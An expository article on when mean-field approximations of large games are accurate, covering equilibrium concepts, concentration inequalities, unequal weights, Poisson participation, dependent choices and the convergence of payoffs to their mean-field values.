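# Mean-field approximation in games with many players: when individual payoffs converge and when shared uncertainty prevents it

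## What a mean-field approximation claims about a large game

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends on others' choices as well as their own. An analyst can write out every combination of choices for two or three people and see who would want to change theirs, but a thousand people have too many combinations to write out. A mean-field approximation replaces the many opponents a player faces with one summary of their behaviour, such as the share who choose each action. The idea comes from statistical physics, where a single average field replaces the separate forces of many particles. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) surveys uses of the approximation in traffic, crowd motion, epidemics, energy production and finance.

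Analysts may use a mean-field approximation to estimate the payoffs that a known pattern of behaviour will produce, to find a strategy that players would have no reason to abandon, or to predict what players already in equilibrium will do. An approximation can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another.

### The going-out game

Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, use a game about social isolation in a pandemic. Each of n players decides, without seeing the others' decisions, whether to stay home or go out. Staying home gives a payoff of h regardless of what the others do. Going out gives 1 − p, where p is the share of the other n − 1 players who are out. Suppose h is 0.6 and there are 101 players. If 30 of the other 100 are out, going out gives 0.7, which is better than staying home. If 50 are out, it gives 0.5, and the player would have done better staying home.

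A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. It can be pure, such as "stay home", or mixed, meaning that it involves chance, such as "go out with probability 0.4". When chance is involved, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

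Suppose every player goes out with the same probability q. The share p of the others who are out then averages q, so going out pays 1 − q on average. If q is below 0.4, going out pays more than the 0.6 from staying home, and any single player would rather go out for certain than with probability q. If q is above 0.4, any single player would rather stay home. The two actions pay the same only at q = 0.4, where a player loses nothing by mixing. So 0.4, or 1 − h in general, is the only symmetric equilibrium. This holds for any number of players because the payoff is linear in p, so its average depends only on the average of p.

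The game also has equilibria in which no player randomizes. With 101 players, one such equilibrium has 41 go out and 60 stay home. Each player who is out sees 40 of the other 100 out and gets exactly 0.6. A player at home who went out instead would see 41 others out and get 0.59. Nobody gains by switching, and this is true whichever 41 players go out.

An ε-equilibrium relaxes the requirement and lets a player gain at most ε by deviating alone. If everybody goes out with probability 0.41, going out pays 0.59 on average, and a player who switches to always staying home gains 0.41 × 0.01, or about 0.004. This gain rules out a Nash equilibrium but is small enough to ignore for most purposes. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Roy Radner, who wanted to describe oligopolies whose firms are only approximately rational.

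### Payoffs that depend on an aggregate

The going-out game is one of many games whose payoff has the form u(a, m), where a is the player's own action and m is the aggregate, a summary of everyone's behaviour. In this game, u(home, m) = 0.6 and u(out, m) = 1 − m. The aggregate can be a single number, as it is here, or a distribution. Laurière and colleagues describe bathers who want to put their towels near an ice-cream stall but away from the crowd, where the aggregate is the distribution of towels along the beach.

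Players can also differ in taste. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2002) gives an example in which each player chooses one of two computers. A player gets 0.1 for choosing the one they like, plus 0.9 times the proportion of opponents whose choice they match. The payoff function u(a, m) then takes a third argument, the player's type.

Game theorists call such games anonymous, because it matters how many others take each action but not which of them do. This assumption fails if a player who goes out cares only about meeting their own acquaintances, because the payoff then depends on who else goes out and not just on the overall share. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) covers models for games that are not anonymous, including those with several populations, networks of interaction, or one major player among many minor ones.

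The aggregate has to be an average, because otherwise one player's influence and the random variation in payoffs may not shrink as the number of players grows. Suppose the bar has a fixed size while the number of potential visitors, n, grows, and the payoff from going out is 1 − k/60, where k is the number of others in the bar. In the symmetric equilibrium there are 24 others there on average, since 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, and each player's probability of going out falls as n rises to keep that average at 24. However large n is, attendance still varies by about 5 either way, which changes the payoff by about 0.08, and one extra visitor still lowers the payoff of everyone inside by 1/60. In the original game, both effects shrink as n grows. One player's choice changes another's payoff by at most 1/(n − 1), and when everyone goes out with probability 0.4, the typical variation in the share is about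 0.05 for 101 players and 0.005 for 10,001.

Dividing by the number of players is therefore an assumption about how the game changes as players are added. It suits a city whose parks and streets expand with its population, but not the bar. Whether the average includes the player's own action matters much less. Lacker (2018), in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, notes that both conventions lead to the same limit, though they can give different exact equilibria when the number of players is finite.

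### The mean-field limit and its equilibrium

As n grows, each player's share in the average goes to zero. The mean-field limit is the simplified game in which a representative player faces a fixed aggregate m and has no influence on it, so the player solves an ordinary decision problem. The only strategic interaction left is the requirement that m equal the average that results when all players respond optimally to it.

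A mean-field equilibrium accordingly has to meet two conditions, which Laurière and colleagues call optimality and consistency:

- the strategy is a best reply to the aggregate m;
- when everyone uses the strategy, the aggregate it produces is m.

If m = 0.3 in the going-out game, the best reply is to go out, so everyone does and the share out is 1, not 0.3. If m = 0.5, everyone stays home. At m = 0.4 the representative player is indifferent, so every strategy is a best reply, and going out with probability 0.4 is the one that reproduces the aggregate. The same equilibrium also describes a population in which 40 percent always go out and 60 percent never do. The two descriptions have the same aggregate and payoffs in the limit, but in the game with 101 players they correspond to different equilibria, the mixed one and the one with 41 people out.

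Lacker proves that a mean-field equilibrium exists whenever u is continuous and the set of actions is compact, as any finite set is. There may be several equilibria, but he also gives a condition, due to Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, under which there is at most one. Roughly, it requires that actions become less attractive as more people take them, and the going-out game satisfies it.

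### Three claims about the finite game

None of this yet connects the limit to a game with finitely many players. Three different statements can make this connection, and "the mean-field approximation is valid" may mean any of them.

1. Payoffs converge: with everyone's strategy held fixed, the payoff to each action approaches its value in the mean-field limit as players are added.
2. The mean-field strategy is nearly optimal: if all n players use it, they are in an ε-equilibrium of the finite game, and ε goes to zero as n grows.
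3. Equilibria converge: the equilibria of the finite games approach a mean-field equilibrium.

The going-out game barely distinguishes these claims, because its mean-field strategy is an exact equilibrium for every n. The differences are clearer if going out instead pays 1 − p², so that crowding lowers the payoff slowly at first and then faster. The mean-field equilibrium then solves m² = 0.4, which gives m ≈ 0.632. In a finite game, the average of p² exceeds the square of the average of p by q(1 − q)/(n − 1). This excess causes a different kind of error under each claim.

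| | 11 players | 101 players | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff from going out when everyone does so with probability 0.632 | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| Most that one player could gain by deviating from 0.632 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Probability of going out in the symmetric equilibrium | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.632 |

Convergence of payoffs, the top row, follows from probability alone, whether or not players optimise. The same calculation works if everyone goes out with probability 0.7 out of habit. An analyst who already knows how people behave needs only this convergence.

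Near-optimality requires more, because the payoff must also stay close to its limiting value after one player deviates. Laurière and colleagues remark that it is still usually easier to prove than convergence of equilibria, and the proof does not require the finite game to have an equilibrium. It also has the clearest practical use. Fischer (2014), in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, points out that the game of interest is often the finite one, which has too many players to compute its equilibria directly. Players can then use the mean-field strategy instead of an equilibrium strategy. They have little to gain by deviating from it alone, but this does not show that they would come to adopt it in the first place.

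Convergence results for equilibria assume that players are already in equilibrium in the finite game. For one-shot games with continuous payoffs, Lacker proves that any limit of finite-game equilibria, as the number of players grows, is a mean-field equilibrium. Lacker and Ramanan (2017), in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, extend this to players whose types are drawn independently at random. If the mean-field game has only one equilibrium, the finite-game equilibria must converge to it. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* contains a similar result for games enlarged by copying each original player many times.

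The converse fails, as an example from Lacker shows. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number multiplied by the average of everyone's picks, their own included. The limit game has two equilibria, everyone at 1 and everyone at 0. Everyone at 0 is an equilibrium because every pick gives a payoff of 0 when the average is 0. In the finite game, a player who switches to 1 while everyone else stays at 0 raises the average to 1/n and receives 1/n. Everyone at 0 is therefore an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/n, consistent with the near-optimality result, but no sequence of exact equilibria approaches it because the only exact equilibrium is everyone at 1.

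The example fails if the average excludes the player's own choice, but Lacker suggests a variant that survives this change. It amounts to a game in which staying home gives a payoff of 0 and going out gives the share of other players who are out, minus 0.4. A population with exactly 40 percent out is a mean-field equilibrium, because everyone is indifferent. With finitely many players using pure strategies, however, no equilibrium has some players out and others at home. If the players who are out are content, each sees at least 40 percent of the others out. Each player at home sees one more person out than that, and so strictly prefers to go out. The only pure equilibria therefore have everybody out or nobody out. Allowing mixed strategies restores the missing equilibrium, with each player going out with probability 0.4. Whether a mean-field equilibrium has counterparts in finite games can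 thus depend on which strategies the analyst allows.

### Expected and realised payoffs

A payoff can mean the average a player expects beforehand or the amount the player receives. In the original game, where everyone goes out with probability 0.4, a player who goes out in a two-player game expects 0.6 but receives either 0 or 1. With 101 players, the payoff from going out falls between 0.5 and 0.7 about 95% of the time, and with 10,001 players, it falls between 0.59 and 0.61 about as often. The expected payoff is 0.6 in all three cases, so comparing only expectations would make the approximation look perfect even for two players.

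A large number of players does not always close the gap. Suppose that, depending on the weather, the share of players going out is 0.2 on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half. The average share is 0.4 and the expected payoff from going out is 0.6, as before, but on any given day the payoff is near 0.8 or near 0.4, whether there are a hundred players or a million. Gradwohl and Kalai similarly point out that a policy that brings half the population out is very different from one with an even chance of bringing out a quarter or three quarters.

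Definitions of equilibrium normally use expected payoffs, and so do most approximation theorems. Djete and Touzi observe that nearly all existing results bound the gain from deviating only on average or in probability, which allows rare but large differences between realised payoffs and their mean-field values. Their own theorems bound the gain uniformly over players and their starting characteristics.

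### Where the idea came from

Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended Nash's existence theorem to games with a continuum of players, where no single player has any weight. He showed that, under a restriction on the payoff functions, such a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Robert Aumann had earlier studied markets with a continuum of traders. In this tradition the infinite population is the model itself, and how closely a finite game resembles it is a separate question.

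Ehud Kalai instead studied games with a large but finite number of players. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai 2004), the published version of the paper with the two-computer example, showed that equilibria of such games survive changes in the order of moves, leaks of information and chances to revise choices. The result assumes, among other conditions, that the players' types are independent.

Mean field games in the narrower sense date from 2006 and 2007, when Lasry and Lions and, independently, the engineers Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines introduced them. Each player controls a state over time, such as a position or a stock of wealth, while the distribution of all players' states evolves. The approach uses one representative player and one distribution. Laurière and colleagues explain that this avoids representing a continuum of players, and with it some awkward mathematics about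 infinitely many independent random draws.

The two founding groups also focused on different links to the finite game. Huang, Malhamé and Caines proved near-optimality, with a bound of order 1/√n on the gain from deviating. According to Fischer, Lasry and Lions were originally motivated by the convergence of equilibria, for which there were still few rigorous results when he wrote in 2014.

### The order of the checks

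The best first step in analysing a particular game is to check whether the aggregate settles near a fixed value as players are added. The next is to check whether payoffs also converge, since a payoff that jumps can turn a tiny error in the aggregate into a large error in the payoff. Any uncertainty that the players share needs measuring at this stage, because adding players will not remove it. These checks are enough for calculating payoffs under known behaviour in a one-shot game, but recommending or predicting a strategy also requires working out what a single player could gain by deviating. If the game runs over time, small errors may build up, and random shocks common to everyone may keep the aggregate moving indefinitely. Whether the finite game's equilibria approach the mean-field equilibrium is worth asking only after these checks, since it is the hardest question to settle and the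 application often does not depend on it. Simulations and data can test the answers at the game's actual number of players.

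## Checking whether the aggregate settles down

In the going-out game, the share of players who go out is random if players randomise or if an analyst does not know their tastes. The mean-field limit replaces this share with a single number. The replacement is safe if the probability that the share is close to that number approaches one as the number of players grows, a property called concentration. The share always concentrates when choices are independent and equally weighted, and simple formulas give the number of players needed for a given precision.

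### How much a share varies

Suppose each of n players goes out with probability q, independently of the rest. Let Xᵢ be 1 if player i goes out and 0 otherwise, so the share of players who go out is M = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. Each player's payoff depends on the share among the other n − 1 players, and the same formulas apply to that share with n − 1 in place of n.

The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Xᵢ has mean q, and so does its square, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Its variance is therefore q − q², or q(1 − q). Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of players out has variance nq(1 − q). Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which gives

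variance of M = q(1 − q)/n.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the aggregate typically falls from its expected value. For q = 0.4, it is 0.049 with 100 players and 0.015 with 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many players. Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n) for any q. This bound is useful in a game whose equilibrium probability changes as players join.

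### The chance of a large miss

Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance to bound the probability P that M differs from q by t or more. Such differences contribute at least Pt² to the average squared difference, which is the variance, q(1 − q)/n. So P is at most q(1 − q)/(nt²).

Hoeffding's inequality uses the independence of all the choices together and gives a far smaller bound in large games. Take any s > 0. M exceeds q by t or more exactly when exp(sn(M − q)) is at least exp(snt), so the probability of this is at most the mean of the first expression divided by the second. Independence splits that mean into n factors, one per player. A lemma of Hoeffding's caps each factor at exp(s²/8) for quantities between 0 and 1, which makes the whole bound exp(ns²/8 − snt). Its lowest value, at s = 4t, is exp(−2nt²). Misses in the other direction obey the same bound, so

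P(|M − q| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The central limit theorem gives an approximation instead of a bound. As n grows, the distribution of the miss divided by its standard deviation approaches the standard normal. For q = 0.4 and a miss of 0.05 or more, the three methods compare as follows.

| | 100 players | 1,000 players | 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev's bound | 0.96 | 0.096 | 0.0096 |
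| Hoeffding's bound | above 1 | 0.013 | 4 × 10⁻²² |
| Normal approximation | 0.31 | 0.0012 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Neither bound is useful with 100 players. Chebyshev's is smaller up to about 450 players; beyond that, Hoeffding's is smaller and shrinks much faster. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of missing by 0.05 takes 9,600 players by Chebyshev's inequality and 1,060 by Hoeffding's, while the normal approximation suggests that about 640 are enough. Most of the gap between 1,060 and 640 comes from a factor that Hoeffding's bound leaves out. Hoeffding published his bounds in 1963, and according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on them until Michel Talagrand restored some missing factors in 1995.

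The central limit theorem adds that the error is approximately normal when n is large. The share therefore lies within about two standard deviations of q 95% of the time, which with 1,000 players means between 0.37 and 0.43. The theorem also shows that the typical error shrinks like 1/√n and no faster, which an upper bound cannot establish. But it does not guarantee accuracy at any particular n. With 100 players, the normal approximation gives a 0.31 chance of an error of 0.05 or more. The exact chance is 0.36, or 0.26 if an error of exactly 0.05 is excluded, which makes a difference because the share moves in steps of 0.01.

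Gradwohl and Kalai apply bounds of this type to the going-out game and put the chance of a miss larger than δ at roughly e^(−δn), but the exponent should contain δ² rather than δ. For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, their expression gives about 10⁻²², while the actual probability is near 0.001. Their conclusion still holds because the correct bound also falls exponentially in n when δ is fixed, but their formula is unsuitable for calculating how many players a game needs.

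### Players who differ

If each player i goes out with their own probability qᵢ, the choices are still independent, so their variances still add and the share settles near the average probability q̄. Its variance is (q̄(1 − q̄) − v)/n, where v is the variance of the qᵢ across players, so for a given average, differences between players make the share steadier. If half the players go out with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.6, the variance is 0.20/n instead of 0.24/n. If 40 percent always go out and the rest never do, the variance is zero. In the earlier weather example, everybody switched between probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 on the same days, so the share never settled. Hoeffding's bound needs no change, because its proof doesn't require identical players.

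The average q̄ must also approach a limit as the population grows. If each wave of newcomers is more inclined to stay home than the last, the share still lies close to q̄ at every n, but q̄ keeps changing, so a limit fitted to a small population will be wrong for a much larger one.

An analyst who does not know the players' tastes can treat those as random too. In Gradwohl and Kalai's version of the game, each player has a separate random payoff h from staying home and goes out if h is below a cutoff C. In equilibrium, C equals the probability that h is at least C. If h is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then C = 0.5. Although no player randomises, from the analyst's point of view each one goes out with probability 0.5, independently of the others, so the share who go out has variance 0.25/n.

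### Several actions and continuous states

If players choose among k bars, the aggregate is a list of k shares. Summing Hoeffding's bound over the shares shows that the chance of any share being off by t or more is at most 2k exp(−2nt²). The number of actions matters little because k is outside the exponential. With ten bars and t = 0.05, adding about 460 players to the original 1,000 brings the bound back to 1.3%.

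Small errors in each action's share can add up to a large error in the distribution. If 1,000 players choose at random among 1,000 bars, each bar's share is almost certain to be within 0.05 of its expected value of 0.001. But about 37% of the bars will be empty, and the errors summed over all bars will be about 0.74. With n players and k actions, the summed error averages at most √(k/n), so when a payoff depends on the whole distribution, the approximation needs many more players than actions.

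With a continuous state, such as a position on a beach or a stock of wealth, there are infinitely many possible values, so comparing shares value by value doesn't work. Most authors instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the players' positions must move to turn one distribution into the other. If there are only two positions, one unit apart, it equals |M − q|. Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026) recall an equivalent definition in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*. Under this definition, the distance is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages of f, over all functions f that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. So if a bather's payoff is the average of such a function over everyone's towel positions, the error in the payoff is at most the Wasserstein distance.

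The distance shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions. For independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound its average by a constant times

- n^(−1/2) in one dimension;
- n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) in two dimensions;
- n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d of three or more.

Halving the error takes four times as many players on a beach, but eight times as many in three dimensions and 64 times as many in six. Fournier and Guillin explain why no better rate is possible for players spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. If the cube is divided into about n small cubes with sides of order n^(−1/d), a fixed fraction of them will often be empty, as many of the bars were. The probability belonging to those empty cubes must then be moved a distance of order n^(−1/d) to reach the nearest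 player.

The results also bound the probability that the distance exceeds x. If the states lie in a bounded region, this bound falls like exp(−cnx²) in one dimension and exp(−cnxᵈ) in d dimensions when d is at least three. The constant c is unspecified, so an analyst can use these results to see how the error scales but not to calculate how many players a particular game needs.

The relevant dimension is often lower than the number of coordinates in each player's state. Dedecker and colleagues show that the dimension of the set on which the states lie can replace the dimension of the surrounding space in such bounds, and Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, likewise tie the rate to an intrinsic dimension. For example, cars on one winding mountain road have three coordinates each but form a one-dimensional population. Many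 payoffs also do not depend on the full distribution. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) notes that the mean squared error of an ordinary average falls like 1/n in any dimension. If a bather minds only the share of towels within 20 metres, the variance of that share is at most 1/(4n), however many other attributes the bathers have. It is therefore useful to identify the aggregate in the payoff function before considering Wasserstein rates.

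### Unequal weights

The share may fail to settle at any realistic number of players even when they choose independently and have no shock in common. One reason is that some players may count for more than others. Give player i a weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and let M = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ. If everyone goes out with probability q, the variance of M is

q(1 − q)(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

When the weights are equal, their squares sum to 1/n, so the reciprocal of the sum of squared weights acts as an effective number of players. This number also appears in Hoeffding's bound. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives a general form in which each quantity can have its own range, and with ranges w₁ to wₙ the bound is 2 exp(−2t²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²)).

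Suppose a tour group makes up 10% of the population and decides as a single unit, while everyone else decides independently. The sum of squares is then at least 0.01, so the effective number of players never exceeds 100 and the standard deviation never falls below 0.049, even with a million other players. The central limit theorem also does not apply. In a large population, the share is near 0.36 when the group stays home and near 0.46 when it goes out, and almost never near its mean of 0.40.

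The variance of the aggregate goes to zero if the largest weight does, because the sum of squared weights is at most the largest weight times the total weight. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound in its proofs. How fast the variance shrinks depends on the distribution of sizes, and for business firms it can be very slow.

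*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) studies an economy whose firms have independent growth shocks. If every firm's growth has standard deviation σ, the growth of total output has standard deviation σh, where h is the square root of the sum of the firms' squared output shares. With a million equal firms and σ = 12%, total output growth has a standard deviation of 0.012% a year, far too little to matter. If firms differ in size, this standard deviation still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of firms, as long as the distribution of sizes has a finite variance.

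Firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the chance that a firm is larger than x is proportional to 1/x. Gabaix cites an estimate from US census data of 1.059 for the exponent of x, which is exactly 1 under Zipf's law. He proves that under Zipf's law the standard deviation of output growth declines like 1/ln n. Roughly, the logarithm arises because the largest of n such firms typically has a size of order n, while total output is of order n ln n. The largest firm's share is therefore about 1/ln n, and its shocks alone move the total by that order. Going from a thousand firms to a million would cut the standard deviation by a factor of about 32 if the firms were equal in size, but only by a factor of 2 under Zipf's law, and halving it again would take a trillion firms.

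The decline also includes a random factor that does not shrink as the number of firms grows, since the largest firms may differ in size between two economies with equally many firms. An analyst who knows the actual sizes can avoid this problem by computing h directly. Gabaix estimates h at 5.3% for the United States in 2008, the same value as in an economy of about 360 equal firms, although the US has millions. Multiplied by σ = 12%, this implies a standard deviation of 0.63% for productivity growth, before any amplification. He also finds that shocks specific to the 100 largest firms account for about a third of the variation in US output growth. di Giovanni and Levchenko (2011), in *Country Size, International Trade, and Aggregate Fluctuations in Granular Economies*, find the same mechanism in a model with many trading countries.

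Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, doubt that the effect explains much of the business cycle. They argue that new shocks reach firms before the economy has finished adjusting to the old ones, so successive shocks partly cancel. In their simulations of a reconstructed US supply network, this makes the volatility of growth about ten times smaller. In earlier models with unsold inventories, slow adjustment amplified the shocks instead, but those models measured the level of output rather than its growth. The dispute is about averaging over time, which doesn't occur in a one-shot game, so the sum of squared weights remains the right quantity to check there. For industries that compete over many periods, theorists often impose a light-tail condition that rules out dominant firms.

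### When the number taking part stays random

An aggregate can also fail to settle because few of the potential players take part. Suppose each of n people takes part with probability λ/n, independently of the rest. The number taking part has mean λ and variance λ(1 − λ/n). As n grows, the variance approaches λ, so it does not shrink relative to the mean, and the distribution of the number taking part tends to the Poisson distribution with mean λ. The bar of fixed size, where a visitor finds 24 others on average, is an example. On about one evening in ten, a visitor finds more than 30 others inside, and the payoff drops below 0.5 although its average is 0.6.

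Cominetti and colleagues derive both kinds of limit for congestion games, in which players choose among resources such as roads and each resource's cost rises with its load. The mean-field equilibrium of such a game is a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no route in use costs more than any alternative available to its drivers.

In their first setting, every driver is on the road, and each driver's weight goes to zero while total demand approaches a limit. The random loads in any sequence of equilibria, pure or mixed, then approach the Wardrop loads, which are constants. Suppose costs rise with load at a rate that stays between two positive limits and does not change too abruptly. Then the root-mean-square gap between a random load and its Wardrop value is at most θ√w, where w is the largest weight and θ depends on total demand, the cost functions and the number of roads in a route. Part of θ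 covers the random variation in the loads, and the rest covers the difference between their means and the Wardrop loads. For a total demand of 1 and two identical roads whose cost equals their load, θ is about 1.9. With 100 equal drivers the bound is therefore 0.19, while the actual gap is 0.05 when everyone picks a road at random. The bound becomes useless if costs barely rise with load. Cominetti and colleagues give an example in which the true error also grows without limit in that case, so a better proof could not remove the problem entirely.

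In the second setting, every driver has a weight of 1 and the probability of being on the road goes to zero. The loads then tend to Poisson variables, so they stay random. For any strategies, the probability of any event involving the load on one road is within u of its value under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, where u is the largest participation probability. The same bound applies to attendance at the bar, so if 10,000 potential visitors each come with probability 0.0024, a Poisson calculation is off by at most 0.0024. If the Poisson mean comes from the limiting equilibrium instead of the finite game, the bound grows to the order of √u, again provided that costs rise fast enough.

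The limiting game in this setting needs a corrected cost function. A driver who joins a road with an average of x other cars faces a random number of them, so the relevant cost is the average of c(1 + X), where X is Poisson with mean x. If c is the square of the number of cars and x is 24, the average cost is 649. Using the mean instead gives 25², or 625, and the gap of 24 remains no matter how many potential drivers there are.

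Which limit applies can completely change the predicted behaviour. Cominetti and colleagues consider two routes between the same towns, each with one road whose travel time equals its load and one whose travel time is always 1. A link that takes no time to cross lets drivers use both load-dependent roads instead. When 100 drivers each have weight 1/100, neither load can exceed 1, and there is an equilibrium in which they all take the link and travel for 2 each, although splitting evenly between the original routes would take only 1.5. When each driver instead has weight 1 and a 1% chance of being on the road, a driver's own car already brings the travel time on a load-dependent road to 1, so nobody takes the link and the drivers split between the original routes.

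Cominetti and colleagues present two years of traffic counts from a road in Dublin, taken in ten-minute intervals between 7:00 and 7:30 on Thursdays, as evidence that real traffic remains random. The counts vary persistently from week to week, and their distribution is close to a Poisson distribution with the same mean. One road is weak evidence, but the comparison is easy to repeat elsewhere by checking whether the variance of the counts is close to their mean, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution.

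A random number of players also affects how many others a participant should expect. Milchtaich (2004), in *Random-Player Games*, considers a game with either one player or a million, with equal probability. A participant should put the odds at a million to one that there are other players, because the large game has a million times as many players. In general, a participant should weight the probability of each possible number of players by that number. The participant's distribution for the number of others matches the outside analyst's distribution for the total only if the total is Poisson.

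### Dependence that does little harm

So far all the choices have been mutually independent, but pairwise independence is enough for concentration. The variance of a sum depends only on the variances of its terms and the covariances of pairs, so the formula q(1 − q)/n and Chebyshev's bound still hold. Hoeffding's exponentially small bound may fail. Suppose somebody tosses ten fair coins and assigns a different non-empty set of them to each of 1,023 players, who go out if their set shows an odd number of heads. Each player goes out with probability 1/2, and any two players are independent. If all ten coins land tails, which has probability 1/1,024, nobody goes out. Otherwise exactly 512 players do. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a miss of 0.5 by 1/1,023, which is almost exact, while Hoeffding's formula would put it below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

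Players may also be dependent on a few others, such as family or neighbours. A dependency graph records this by linking players whose choices may be related, in such a way that any two groups with no link between them are independent. If no player has more than Δ links, each row of the table of covariances has at most Δ + 1 entries that are not zero, and the variance of the share is at most (Δ + 1)q(1 − q)/n. *Graph Cascades* (2026) includes a proof of the matching version of Hoeffding's bound,

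P(|M − q| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(Δ + 1)).

The proof colours the graph so that linked players never have the same colour, which takes at most Δ + 1 colours. Players of the same colour are independent, so the usual argument works within each colour, and the proof then combines the results using Hölder's inequality.

In effect, dependence of this kind divides the number of players by Δ + 1. If 4,000 people live in households of four that always decide together, Δ is 3 and the bound is the same as for 1,000 independent players, which matches the 1,000 independent decisions being made. The aggregate still settles down if the number of links per player grows with the population, as long as it grows more slowly. With 10,000 players and 99 links each, the standard deviation for q = 0.4 is at most 0.049. Gradwohl and Kalai report that earlier work has extended the robustness of equilibria in large games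 to types that are only pairwise independent and to types with a dependency graph.

Counting the links of the best-connected player can be too pessimistic. If one person decides where to go after watching everybody else, while the others choose independently, that person has n − 1 links and the bound above is useless. A theorem by Svante Janson replaces Δ + 1 with the graph's fractional chromatic number, a refined count of the colours needed. In this example that number is 2, so the watcher reduces the effective number of players by at most half. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) gives a new proof of the theorem. *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (2015) gives a different bound for players who go out with probability 1/2. It is at most the usual bound, doubled once for each player outside the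 largest group with no links among its members. This weakens the bound only slightly with one watcher, but makes it useless with a thousand households.

The result depends on who watches whom. If everybody else sometimes copies one celebrity, the followers' choices also become correlated with one another, so the graph has to link every pair. The effective number of players in the bound is then one. Because this kind of correlation does not fade, the share keeps varying however many followers join.

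## Checking whether payoffs follow the aggregate

Once the aggregate M settles near a fixed value m, the mean-field limit replaces the payoff u(M) with u(m). In the going-out game, the resulting payoff error is the same size as the error in the share, because the payoff from going out, 1 − p, changes by as much as the share does. For other payoffs, whether the error vanishes and how fast depends mostly on how u behaves near m.

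From here on, n is the number of opponents a player faces and M is the share of those opponents who go out, so the formulas need no correction for the player's own choice.

### The continuity argument

Suppose that M concentrates at m, that u is never larger than B in absolute value, and that u is continuous at m. Take any ε > 0. By continuity there is a distance δ such that u(M) is within ε of u(m) whenever M is within δ of m. The error is then at most ε when the aggregate is close and at most 2B when it is not, so its average size satisfies

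E|u(M) − u(m)| ≤ ε + 2B · P(|M − m| > δ).

Because M concentrates, the probability on the right goes to zero, so for large n the error is below 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the error goes to zero. The bound applies to the average distance between the realised payoff and u(m), so it covers realised payoffs as well as expected ones. The only assumption it makes about M is concentration, so it also holds when players have unequal weights or mildly dependent choices.

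Sergei Bernstein used this argument in 1912 to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function. *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (Konstantopoulos, Yuan and Zazanis, 2016) retells his proof. If every opponent independently goes out with probability q, a player's expected payoff is a polynomial in q, the Bernstein polynomial of u. By Bernstein's theorem, if u is continuous on [0, 1], the error goes to zero uniformly in q. Uniform convergence helps when q itself changes as players join, as equilibrium probabilities often do.

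Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, use the same polynomials for a different purpose. In their model the population is infinite, but each individual plays in a small group drawn from it at random. The population share therefore does not fluctuate randomly, but the share within a group does. A larger population would not reduce this variation, because the relevant n is the number of opponents who affect a player's payoff. If only four neighbours affect it, n is 4 whatever the population size.

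### How fast payoffs converge

A payoff is Lipschitz with constant L if it never changes by more than L times the change in the share. The average error is then at most L times the average of |M − q|, which is at most the standard deviation of M. For independent choices this gives

E|u(M) − u(q)| ≤ L√(q(1 − q)/n).

Cui and Pillichshammer (2023), in *Bernstein approximation and beyond*, give a short proof of a more general version, in which u changes by at most L|x − y|^α between shares x and y, for some α between 0 and 1. The exponent 1/2 in the bound becomes α/2. A payoff of 1 − √|p − 0.4|, which has a sharp spike at 0.4, satisfies the condition with α = 1/2. Its error at q = 0.4 shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many players, compared with four times as many under the α = 1 bound.

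Errors in expected payoffs are usually much smaller than these bounds, because misses above and below q partly cancel. If u is twice differentiable, its Taylor expansion around q is

u(M) ≈ u(q) + u′(q)(M − q) + ½u″(q)(M − q)².

The middle term averages zero and (M − q)² averages q(1 − q)/n, so the expected payoff differs from u(q) by approximately

u″(q)q(1 − q)/(2n).

This difference is the bias of the mean-field formula. Elizaveta Voronovskaya proved in 1932 that n times the true bias converges to n times this expression. For finite n, Konstantopoulos and colleagues show that if u″ is Lipschitz with constant K, the expression differs from the true bias by at most about K/(21n^(3/2)).

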